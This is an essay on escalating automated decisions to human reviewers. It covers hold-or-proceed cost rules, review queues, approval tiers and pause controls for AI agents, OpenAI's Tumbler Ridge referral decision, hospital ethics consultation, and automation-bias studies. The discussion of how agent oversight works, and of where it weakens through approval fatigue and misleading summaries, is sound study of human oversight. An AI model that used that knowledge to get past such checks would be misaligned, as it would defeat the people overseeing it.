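| Make a safe stop | Pull a self-driving car over to the roadside | The action is already under way, and both continuing and halting abruptly are dangerous |

To choose between refusing for now and proceeding, a designer needs to know how much of the harm would happen before the reviewer answers. Call this share *s*. If an action has probability *p* of being bad, a bad action costs *H*, and delaying a harmless one costs *h*, it is better to hold the action when

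*psH* > (1 − *p*)*h*.

Suppose, as before, that a bad action costs 100 and a short delay to a harmless purchase costs 1. In the running example, holding the purchase is worthwhile for judgment-only conflicts if more than 16% of the harm would occur before an agent answers, and for rule-only conflicts if more than 60% would. When a thief walks out of a shop with the goods, all the harm occurs immediately, so the company should hold both kinds. If a warehouse ships the goods the next day and an agent answers within the hour, the order can proceed because almost none of the harm would occur before the answer.

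A viral post is like the purchase in the shop, because nearly all of its views have happened by the end of a five-day wait. The Oversight Board therefore wanted Meta to remove or hide potentially severe violations during review and post a notice in their place. For less severe violations, Meta can take a partial step, such as showing the post to fewer people. Meta also has a channel for correcting wrongful removals after they happen, which the Board contrasts with cross-check, which tries to prevent them.

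Holding an urgent action can also harm people, as it did the four patients who waited for drugs during the Philadelphia trial. Faster review reduces the harm whether the system holds the action or lets it proceed.

### When nobody answers

If the card company's reviewers have 30 hours for each 10,000 actions instead of the 39 they need, they can review 600 conflicts. If they take the 300 judgment-only conflicts first, they have time for 300 of the rule-only ones. The other 188, which contain about three bad actions, go unanswered. Without a time limit, every further 10,000 actions add another 188 cases to the queue, and the wait keeps growing. Meta's list-based queue had this problem because the lists sent it more posts than the staff could review.

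A time limit stops the queue from growing, but the system then needs a default verdict for cases that run out of time. On the costs used earlier, letting the 188 purchases through would lose about 308, and blocking them would lose about 925. But letting them through would waive a written rule whenever reviewers didn't answer in time, and a thief who learned this could flood the queue with decoys and wait. Blocking avoids both problems. If it costs too much, the company can narrow the rule or hire more reviewers. For judgment-only conflicts, blocking is the cheaper default.

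When a refusal could cause serious harm, the system should not block by default. It should send an unanswered case to a second person on call, with a shorter deadline, before applying any verdict. Whenever the system applies a verdict without review, it should tell the person affected, so that they can appeal, and record the lapse separately from real reviews. Otherwise, 188 unread refusals would look like 188 cases in which a reviewer agreed with the rule.

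The quality of the default depends on the quality of the first decision. The Board recommended that Meta use past reversal rates to decide how soon the first decision should take effect and what to do with a post in the meantime. Meta agreed to analyse the rates but would not base current decisions on them, because that could create an assumption of guilt before review. But removing posts that nobody has read when a time limit expires already presumes guilt. Past reversal rates would at least show how often that presumption is wrong.

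### Approval tiers for AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, raise the same questions many times an hour. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) survey current practice in a companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. One of their examples is Operator, an OpenAI agent with three tiers of control:

- *User confirmation*: the agent asks before taking an action with consequences in the real world.
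- *Supervised mode*: on sensitive sites such as email, the agent works only under the user's active supervision, which OpenAI calls "watch mode".
- *Refusal*: the agent declines some high-risk tasks altogether.

The tiers roughly match how much a person's approval can achieve. Confirmation suits an action that the user can judge from a short description. Supervision suits a site where small steps could add up to something the user would not want. Refusal suits tasks that the provider does not want any user to authorise, just as no card company employee may waive the sanctions rule.

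Other platforms give the reviewer more options. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for simple confirmation or return control to a person, who may change the details of an action or add context before it runs. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. Editing is valuable because a reviewer who can only approve or reject may approve a flawed action to keep the useful part.

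Singapore's government framework for agents lists four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Only unusual behaviour resembles a conflict between the rules and the learned judgment. The other three can require approval even when both permit the action, so they can catch some of the mistakes that both make.

In the designs Bengio and colleagues describe, an agent resumes only after a person makes an explicit, recorded decision, so silence never counts as permission. The pause also has to operate outside the agent's own reasoning so that the agent cannot switch it off. An IBM framework adds intermediate steps between allowing everything and shutting the agent down, such as limiting how often it may use its tools or cutting it off from sensitive resources. Stopping halfway can leave a task partly done, for example with a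 customer's records copied to a new database but only partly deleted from the old one. Google Cloud therefore suggests grouping an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them together.

An agent's user, like a doctor facing a drug alert, knows what they wanted but is not an independent judge of it. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue, in which users start approving prompts without checking them, as a core weakness of these controls.

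One proposed answer is graduated autonomy, in which an agent that performs well needs to ask for approval less often. This makes sense for common actions, but a clean record is weak evidence about rare mistakes, as with the supply-chain agents that made no false escalations in 20 runs. Irreversible actions should therefore require approval for longer than the agent's overall record suggests.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

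In some escalations, the company has already stopped the conduct on its own service and must still decide whether to tell someone outside the company. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then took her own life. By 21 February, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) had reported that OpenAI banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without referring her to the police.

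On 26 February, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026) states that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". After the police released the attacker's name, the company discovered that she had used a second account and gave it to the police.

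The *Wall Street Journal* reported a disagreement among staff that the letter does not mention, and other outlets relayed its reporting. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed the posts. Some urged senior managers to contact the police, but the managers decided against it. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

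The reports differ on how alarmed the staff were. The Decoder says some employees saw red flags for possible violence. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) says they saw signs of an imminent risk of serious harm, which would come close to meeting the company's threshold. The conversations were still not public in April, so outsiders could not judge which description was fairer.

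The Next Web presents the lower threshold as something OpenAI has done since the decision not to report. O'Leary writes that the company began refining its criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. The new criteria allow for a user posing an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a conversation. She writes that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account if it discovered it today. After the shooting, she committed OpenAI to strengthening the criteria further with the Canadian government, setting up a direct contact with Canadian police, getting better at finding banned users who return, and periodically reassessing the thresholds of its automated detection.

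If the new criteria were already in force before 10 February, they evidently did not lead to another review of the closed case. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had kept the conversations. A company that loosens its criteria for escalation can apply the new criteria to cases it has already closed, starting with those its reviewers disagreed about.

If the press accounts are right, the referral also had to pass the same kind of chain as a removal under cross-check, where any one level could stop it. For a possible killing, a company might prefer to let either the reviewers or the managers make the referral. This would report more harmless people to the police, and O'Leary stresses the privacy of users who never meant any harm. The right threshold depends on how many similar accounts reviewers see and how many of those users go on to hurt someone, which a single case cannot show. If 1 in 1,000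 did, referring them all would mean reporting 999 harmless people for every attacker. The Next Web notes that nobody can know whether a report would have led the police to act or prevented the attack.

The ban was a weak interim measure because it ended the conversations without reducing any danger outside ChatGPT. It also cut off the company's best view of what the user did next, at least until the second account was discovered.

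In a letter dated 23 April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the community for not alerting the police. The Next Web reported at the time that the new referral criteria were voluntary, and that no Canadian law required AI companies to report threats they found on their services.

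## Deciding hard moral cases as a group, as hospital ethics committees do

Most escalation procedures send a case to one reviewer at a time, but in many moral disputes at hospitals, a small group discusses the case with the people involved and then advises them. About 86% of US general hospitals had such a service, known as clinical ethics consultation, according to *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021). Fox and colleagues sampled 600 hospitals in 2017 and 2018 and questioned the person most involved in ethics work at each one that took part.

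### How a consultation works

Suppose a man with advanced lung disease has spent three weeks on a ventilator. His daughter wants treatment to continue, but the intensive-care doctor believes it is only prolonging his death. The daughter, the doctor or a nurse can ask for an ethics consultation. Every active service in the survey accepted requests from anyone involved in the case, and only 2.4% required the doctor's permission first.

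A small team usually handles each case, although 19% of hospitals rely mainly on a single consultant and 16% on a full committee. The median number of people per case is four. Physicians make up 24% of those who do this work and nurses 23%, followed by social workers, chaplains and administrators at roughly 10% each. Lay people make up 4%, lawyers 3% and ethicists 2%.

More than 90% of ethics services often or always read the patient's record and talk to the staff, but only 70% talk one-on-one with the patient or family that often. At the University of California's hospital in Irvine, the ethics team usually met the treating team within 24 hours of a request, according to *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults*.

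In the ventilator case, the team would ask about the man's chances of recovery, what he used to say about living on machines, and what the law and hospital policy allow. It would then try to bring the daughter and the doctor to an agreement, or at least find out exactly where they disagree. In *Ethics consults the talking cure*, a commentator describes consultants as mediators, not experts who drop in and tell everyone what is right. Services record 81% of consultations in the patient's medical record, and 52% get a detailed description or analysis there.

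Ethics consultations usually result in advice. On average, services recommended a single best course in 46% of cases, described a range of acceptable options in 50%, and made no recommendation in the rest. The doctor and the patient, or whoever speaks for the patient, keep the authority to decide, which probably makes people more willing to ask for a consultation.

### From Seattle to the accreditation rule

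Early committees had more power. In the early 1960s, the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center had too few dialysis machines for all its patients, so a committee of mostly lay people chose who would receive treatment. Its members considered factors such as income, marriage and churchgoing. After *Life* magazine described their work in 1962, critics objected that the committee was ranking lives by its members' own middle-class standards.

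Karen Ann Quinlan was a young woman in a persistent vegetative state. In 1976, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that her father could have her respirator removed if her doctors and a hospital ethics committee agreed that she had no reasonable possibility of regaining awareness. The court therefore asked the committee to judge her medical prognosis, not whether her life was worth prolonging.

Hospitals developed consultation services over the following years. In 1992, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, required them to have some way of addressing ethical concerns (American Medical News, 2008). A hospital could satisfy that requirement without giving a committee any power over treatment.

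### The Schneiderman trial

Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published the best-known test of ethics consultation in *JAMA* in 2003. Nurses in intensive care units at seven US hospitals identified adult patients whose care involved, or would soon involve, a conflict over values. The conflicts were within the care team, between the team and the family, or among relatives over who should speak for the patient. The researchers randomly assigned 278 patients to be offered a consultation and 273 to usual care, in which staff could still request one.

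Among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group stayed about three fewer days (8.7 against 11.6), according to Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*. They also spent 1.4 fewer days in intensive care and 1.7 fewer on a ventilator. AHRQ's *Ethics consultations can help resolve conflicts*, a summary from the US government agency that supported the study, reports that 87% of the doctors, nurses and patients or their representatives found the consultations helpful.

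Of the 278 patients offered a consultation, only 211 received one, and 77 of the 273 assigned to usual care also received one. This kind of crossover usually makes a real effect look smaller and seldom creates a false one, although Uday Nanavaty, the doctor who wrote the commentary for Relias Media, thought it made the results hard to attribute to the consultations.

A more serious problem is that the main comparison covers only patients who died. Suppose a consultation persuades a family to stop treatment on the fourth day for a patient who would otherwise have gone home. That patient is then counted among those who died after a short stay, which improves the trial's main result. About 63% of the consultation group died, against 58% in usual care. The difference was not statistically significant, and AHRQ presents it as allaying fears that consultation is a pretext for "pulling the plug".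 But with groups of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 percentage points fewer deaths to 13 more. Nanavaty also thought the trial might have been too small to detect a difference.

The review *Clinical ethics consultations* notes that the researchers called the treatment "nonbeneficial" because the patients died in hospital. Nobody knew on the day of the consultation that they would. Fewer days of treatment before death may be kinder to the patient, but they do not show that the team gave good advice.

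Later evidence is similar. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that ethics consultation shortened intensive-care stays by an average of 1.2 days without affecting mortality. A broader group of measures to help relatives make decisions, including ethics consultation, may have shortened stays among patients who died, but not among patients as a whole.

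### Criticisms and replies

Fox led an earlier national survey in 1999 and 2000, published in 2007, and repeated many of its questions in the later one.

| | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with a consultation service | 81% | 86% |
| Median cases per service in the past year | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated cases nationwide per year | 35,000 | 68,000 |
| Consultants with a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics | 5% | 8% |
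| Hospitals that formally evaluate their service | 28% | 19% |
| Services that must notify the patient or family beforehand | 59% | 25% |

A team that sees three cases a year has little chance to learn from experience. The rise in the national total of consultations came almost entirely from hospitals with at least 400 beds, and the median at those with more than 500 beds was 32 a year. Fox says in Relias Media's *Data Show Larger-Than-Expected Market for Ethics Consultation Training* that cases at small hospitals also tend to be less complex. But a low count does not mean that moral conflicts are rare. A companion paper, also titled *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox and Duke, 2021), found that a hospital's size and location affected the number of consultations mainly through how it staffed its ethics service.

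The quality of ethics consultation is uneven. In 2018, 41% of consultants had learned the work without formal supervision. In *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation*, Fox (2016) describes concerns that services operate with little oversight and that poor ones might harm patients. Professional bodies have responded with standards, a code of ethics and a certification programme. But the share of consultants with advanced training did not change by a statistically significant amount, and formal evaluation became less common. Fox and colleagues suspect that the professional bodies' efforts mainly reached large teaching hospitals.

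Most consultants appear to be hospital staff, and 55% of services must notify the attending doctor before a consultation, more than twice the share that must notify the patient or family. A daughter who disagrees with a doctor may reasonably doubt that the doctor's colleagues are neutral. The argument for insiders is that they understand the medicine, can reach the people involved and can meet within a day. This is a good reason to have them on the team, but it does not explain why so few members come from outside.

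Ethics committees have no agreed way to measure whether their advice was right. No later event establishes whether stopping a patient's ventilator was the right decision, for example. One option is to judge the process, such as whether the team got the medical facts right and heard the family. Ethics leaders from several health systems have also formed a group to develop shared measures, according to Health Care Ethics USA, starting with the number of consultations and the time they take. Those figures describe the workload more than the quality of the advice.

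Another check would be to give several committees the same written case and compare their recommendations. Services already differ in the kind of answer they give: in the survey, 15% never recommended a single best course and 8% always did. If two competent committees recommend opposite courses on the same facts, the outcome for the family depends partly on which hospital the patient was taken to. Such disagreement would be a reason to give any one committee's advice less weight. Agreement would not prove the committees right, because they may share the same assumptions.

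### A finding with legal force

In Texas, a committee's finding can allow a hospital to stop life support against a family's wishes. The state's Advance Directives Act dates from 1999, and legislators rewrote the procedure in Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3162* (2023). It now applies only to patients who lack capacity or cannot communicate. In the ventilator case, it would run as follows:

1. The doctor refuses the daughter's request to continue treatment, and an ethics or medical committee reviews the refusal. The doctor may not sit on the committee, and life support continues during the review.
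2. The daughter receives at least seven days' notice. She may bring close relatives and up to four other people, including a lawyer, and explain her reasons. The committee then deliberates without her or the treating doctors.
3. The committee gives her a written decision with its reasoning.
4. If the committee sides with the doctor, the hospital must try to transfer the patient to a provider willing to continue. After 25 days it may stop life support, but it must continue pain relief and, with some exceptions, artificial feeding.

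Patients' families had complained that the 1999 law gave them too little say and too little time to find another provider, while doctors and hospitals wanted more protection from lawsuits, according to Legal Talk Texas, a law firm's blog. Hospitals previously had to give 48 hours' notice of the meeting and continue treatment for a further 10 days (House Research Organization, *Amending provisions related to life-sustaining care and DNR orders*, 2023). The new deadlines give families a more realistic chance of arranging a transfer.

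The reform leaves other objections unresolved. The procedure provides no outside review of the committee's finding. A judge can extend the 25 days, but decides only whether there is a reasonable expectation that more time will produce a willing provider. The committee also still belongs to the hospital that employs or works with the doctor.

The law forbids committees to judge a patient's quality of life, but they must consider whether treatment would cause severe, untreatable pain that its benefit does not outweigh. The legislature declared that this is not a quality-of-life judgment, but it is hard to weigh pain against the benefit of staying alive without making one. The ban on quality-of-life judgments may still prevent cruder reasoning, especially because a separate provision bars committees from considering an existing disability unless it is medically relevant.

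Texas must now also publish the number of committee meetings each year and the number of patients whose treatment hospitals withheld or withdrew after the deadline, according to FindLaw. Advisory services rarely have such figures. The figures will show how often the procedure ends with treatment withheld or withdrawn, but not how many of those decisions were justified.

### What carries over to automated systems

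Full committees are far too slow for most conflicts in an automated system. If four people each spend two hours on a case, the case takes eight hours of work. In the running example, sending 1% of the 788 conflicts to a committee would take about 64 hours, more than the 39 hours that single reviewers need for all of them. A committee is worth this effort only when many later cases depend on its answer, or when one case has very high stakes.

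The group should also take cases in which the facts are clear but reviewers still disagree. For example, a customer with a gambling problem asks his card company to block payments to betting sites. Three months later, at two in the morning, he asks it to lift the block. The rule forbids the payment, while the learned judgment permits it because the purchase is plainly his own. Reviewers may disagree about whether to respect his earlier wish or his present one, and calling him will not settle it. The group could decide how to treat such requests, and the company could apply its decision to later ones.

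Written reasons would help because the agents who apply the decision need to know which facts it depended on. If the group decided mainly because the customer had asked for protection from himself, the same reasoning would not cover a block that his bank had imposed. The record should also include the strongest argument the group rejected, so that a later group can tell whether new evidence affects that argument.

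Including *several disciplines* is useful if the members know different things. A fraud analyst, a lawyer and someone who works with problem gamblers would each notice facts that the others miss, while three managers from the same department probably would not. The company should also include someone it does not employ, since hospital committees are weakest on independence.

*Access for those affected* may be the most valuable feature to copy, because it does not depend on the system noticing a conflict. A customer's complaint could reveal one of the 15 harmless purchases in the running example that both checks forbid. This works only if the company notifies its customers, and hospitals are a poor model here because a falling share of their services are required to notify patients.

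Advice may also work less well outside a hospital, because an automated system may have nobody who, like a doctor, receives the advice and then decides. The company should name a manager who must either follow the group's advice or explain in writing why not. If it makes the group's findings binding instead, it should require notice, a hearing and a written decision, as Texas does, keep whoever made the first decision out of the group, and add an outside appeal on the merits.

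### Practising moral judgment

Committee members and individual reviewers both need some way to improve at this work. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, propose structured group sessions, partly inspired by how early monastic communities made decisions. They ran three pilots in 2024, with 13 employees of an Italian digital services company, 20 people at an AI ethics workshop and 15 university students.

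Each group considered a particular AI application, such as a chatbot for students. Participants first wrote notes alone and chose one recommendation. They read it aloud without explaining or defending it, while the others wrote it down. Each person then read out someone else's recommendation that seemed especially relevant. At the company, where the session lasted four hours, small groups then agreed on a shortlist.

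The company's employees rated their comfort at 4.8 out of 5 and how much the session stimulated ethical reflection at 4.2. The company used a report of the session when developing its AI assistant for searching internal documents. But the evidence consists of questionnaires, worksheets, informal feedback and the researchers' own observations of sessions they moderated. The pilots had no comparison group, and participants commented on system design rather than deciding escalated cases. The pilots show that people will take part and mostly enjoy it, but not whether their later decisions improve.

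Having members write down their views before discussion still seems worth copying, because a junior member can then record a view before hearing the manager's. It does not remove the pressure to agree. Some company employees felt that the method gave everyone an equal voice, but others still worried about hierarchy. One student working alone would have prioritized sustainability, but the group settled on shared concerns such as data privacy. A committee that records only its final recommendation would lose a view like that student's.

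### Language models as ethics advisers

Some researchers are testing whether language models can give useful ethical advice, but no published trial appears to have used one in live hospital consultations. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit in which five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered yes or no to 60 written medical dilemmas, three times each. The audit can show whether a patient's treatment would depend on which model the hospital had bought, but not which model is right, since agreement among models is no better evidence that an answer is right than agreement among committees.

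Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, study how far models agree with people on cases about patient autonomy. In the pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), participants compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 20 dilemmas from his *New York Times* column and judged which was more useful. Their judgments partly reflect how well the advice is written. The researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to reduce differences in style.

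All of these studies start from a dilemma someone has already written down. In the ventilator case, a consultation team can ask the daughter what the man told her about living on machines, which a model working only from the medical record might never learn.

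## Presenting the case to the reviewer

Most reviewers of automated decisions work from whatever the system shows them, whereas a hospital ethics team gathers its own facts. If the system shows its verdict, reviewers may accept it instead of checking for themselves, a tendency researchers call *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research.

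Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer can act on wrong advice, for example by refusing a legitimate purchase that the system flagged as fraud, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Some reviewers make the opposite mistake and distrust good advice.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested the first form on 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Every mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

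| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares the radiologists' scores after correct and incorrect suggestions, but doesn't compare either with their scores after no suggestion. If the correct suggestions raised scores, the gap between the two overstates the harm done by the incorrect ones. A system in use would probably also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40.

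Experience sometimes protects people from being misled by AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

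Experience helped less when the AI failed to flag a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked 10 readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI program. On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. An eye-tracker recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these images, and the researchers concluded that the readers had searched less.

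The readers did better on the 14 harmless cases that the program wrongly flagged, clearing 39% of them with AI against 21% without. But a general reluctance to recall women in the second round would also explain both results, since readers would miss more cancers and clear more harmless cases. The readers always worked without AI first, so the study cannot separate the effect of the program from that of a second reading. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little practice with AI. Hall also quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that people used to a good system may not notice when a software update makes it worse, and recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on its own patients' images.

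### Whether to show a recommendation

A company could label each conflict with the verdict that is most often right for that kind of conflict. In the running example, the label would be "permit" for both kinds. It would be right in 762 of the 788 cases and wrong in the 26 that the reviewer is there to find.

Suppose the label reduced an 80% detection rate by the same proportion as in the mammogram study. The reviewer would then catch about 44% of the bad actions, or 11 of the 26 instead of 21. Rule-only conflicts would no longer be worth reviewing, because they require a detection rate of at least 61%. We can't predict the size of the effect on card fraud from a radiology experiment, but a recommendation that is 97% accurate can still make review pointless.

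Broader evidence also gives little reason to expect a person and an AI to do better together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites this result. People still often do better with AI advice than without it. But if the AI is more accurate, adding a person who sees the same information can easily make the final decision worse.

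Hiding the recommendation is hard because, if every case in the queue is a conflict, an agent who sees that a rule forbids the purchase can infer that the learned judgment permits it. The company could prevent this by mixing in a random sample of actions that both checks permit, which it needs anyway to find mistakes the two checks share. The agent would still see the rules and the facts, but could not infer either verdict just from the case being in the queue.

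### Before or after the reviewer decides

A compromise is to show the verdicts only after the reviewer has recorded a view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared this design with several others. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

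In the baseline designs, participants either had no AI or saw an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Three other designs were meant to make participants think first, by requiring them to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table gives the share of meals on which participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| Design | All meals | Meals on which the AI was wrong |
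|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| The three designs that made people think first | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, making people think first more than tripled their success, but they still did much worse than people without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

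Overall accuracy hardly changed because thinking first also made participants less accurate when the AI was right. The figures imply that in those cases they found the ingredient about 67% of the time with the slower designs, compared with 72% with the immediate suggestion. The slower designs raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when it was right. If every error matters equally, they are worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

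On the earlier figures, the card company loses 100 when a bad action gets through and 5 when a harmless one is blocked. If the same 19-point gain and 5-point loss applied, making agents think first would be worthwhile when a recommendation to permit is wrong more than 1.3% of the time. Counting the extra 30 seconds as a sixth of a review raises that threshold to about 2.2%. A recommendation to permit is wrong in 6% of judgment-only conflicts and 1.6% of rule-only ones, so the extra step is worth taking for the first group and doubtful for the second.

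People may resist the better design. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants who liked and trusted an interface more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. A company that chose its review screen by asking agents which they preferred could therefore pick the one that misleads them most. The slower designs also gave more help to people who enjoy mental effort.

Later evidence on radiologists suggests that committing to a view before seeing the AI's offers limited protection against its errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and altered 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling them. The radiologists followed the altered rating in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when it appeared first, and abandoned a correct view for it in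 61 of 180 (33.9%) when it appeared after their own reading.

The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the first includes readers who would have made the same mistake without the AI, while the second counts only people who changed a correct answer. Even so, in a third of the second group's readings, the reader replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one.

Recording the agent's first view is still useful because it lets the company see when advice changed an answer and whether the change was an improvement. The company should also ask why, since an agent who becomes more confident without looking at the case again has not provided a second check. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Those who changed their rating gave a balanced mix of reasons, including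 that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, while those who changed only their confidence mostly said that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

### Whether to explain the verdict

The evidence is mixed on whether an explanation helps the reviewer spot bad reasoning, as it is meant to. The participants who found the right ingredient only 8% of the time saw an explanation that gave the carbohydrate saving and similarity in flavour for each suggested replacement. These figures could be accurate even though the AI had picked the wrong ingredient to replace, so reading them carefully would not have exposed the error.

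Pesapane's team had more success with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. The share of readings in which radiologists followed altered advice fell to 17.8% when the AI came first and 17.2% when it came second. Heatmaps may help because a radiologist can look at the coloured area and see whether anything is there. But every radiologist read the cases with heatmaps last, after two rounds with the same images, so practice may account for some of the gain.

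Another experiment found almost no benefit from this kind of explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a visual explanation added. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The study measured overall accuracy, so it could have missed an improvement that occurred only on scans the AI got wrong.

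Showing the AI's confidence might be simpler. RSNA, the radiological society that published the 2023 mammogram experiment, reports that Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Buçinca and colleagues tried something close to the first idea by showing a message with the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure. Participants who saw this message did not perform significantly better than those who saw only the AI's suggestion and explanation.

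### A clearer screen that raised confidence

Escalated cases increasingly concern AI agents, whose records can run to dozens of steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on how well people check such records. The agent they used, Magentic-UI, browses websites to carry out a user's request and lists its actions beside screenshots.

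The first study found that people missed small errors with large effects. One task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Participants noticed three of those estimates but still did not reach the right answer.

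The second study compared three summaries of an agent's work:

- A *flowchart* showed the steps that the agent took.
- A *citation* summary described the result in prose, with links to screenshots.
- A *specification* listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed.

When the agent's result was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citation summary and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. The participants' comments help explain it. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a sensible plan is no evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

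The researchers then built an interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, listed the assumptions, and linked every item to the relevant part of the record. They compared it with a copy of the original interface. They gave each participant four tasks per interface, and half of the tasks had wrong results.

| | Original interface | New interface |
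|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when the participant caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when the participant missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The accuracy gain was two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, and that the two extra correct judgments came from people accepting good results that others had rejected with the original interface. The new interface saved time, but it didn't help participants catch more errors, which is the improvement a company would want if it uses reviewers to stop bad actions.

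The rise in confidence is harmful if it leads a reviewer to stop checking sooner. The green ticks probably caused part of the rise. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's own record listed it as met, even if it wasn't. With 12 participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Participants could also redo the task in a browser, which may have hidden differences between the interfaces.

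The list of assumptions still seems worth copying. Participants praised it because it revealed choices the agent had made without asking, and in the second study some used it to find errors. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. If the card company's system found no purchases along the route, the screen should report that rather than state that the customer did not travel.

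### One side's reasons or both

A reviewer who sees only the winning verdict and its reasons is in the same position as the people who saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately. If the system shows both sides, the reviewer at least knows that a case exists for the other answer. None of the experiments above gave people two opposing machine verdicts with reasons for each, so the advantage of showing both sides is plausible but unproven.

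The constraint module can give the exact rule and the exact facts that triggered it, but a learned model's reasons are usually a reconstruction. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research showing that explanations written by generative models may not match the process that produced the answer. If the screen presents both sets of reasons in the same format, an agent may give a fluent paragraph from the model more weight than a one-line rule. The company could label the model's reasons as an estimate and list the facts that supported the opposite verdict beside them.

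### A sample case file

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model for organising a case file. It tests whether AI agents stay within an organisation's policies over long interactions, averaging 14.7 turns. Software first checks each run against the policy and the record of what happened, and language models then judge what remains unclear. A person reviews the run if the models disagree materially or have low confidence, or if the evidence supports more than one reading.

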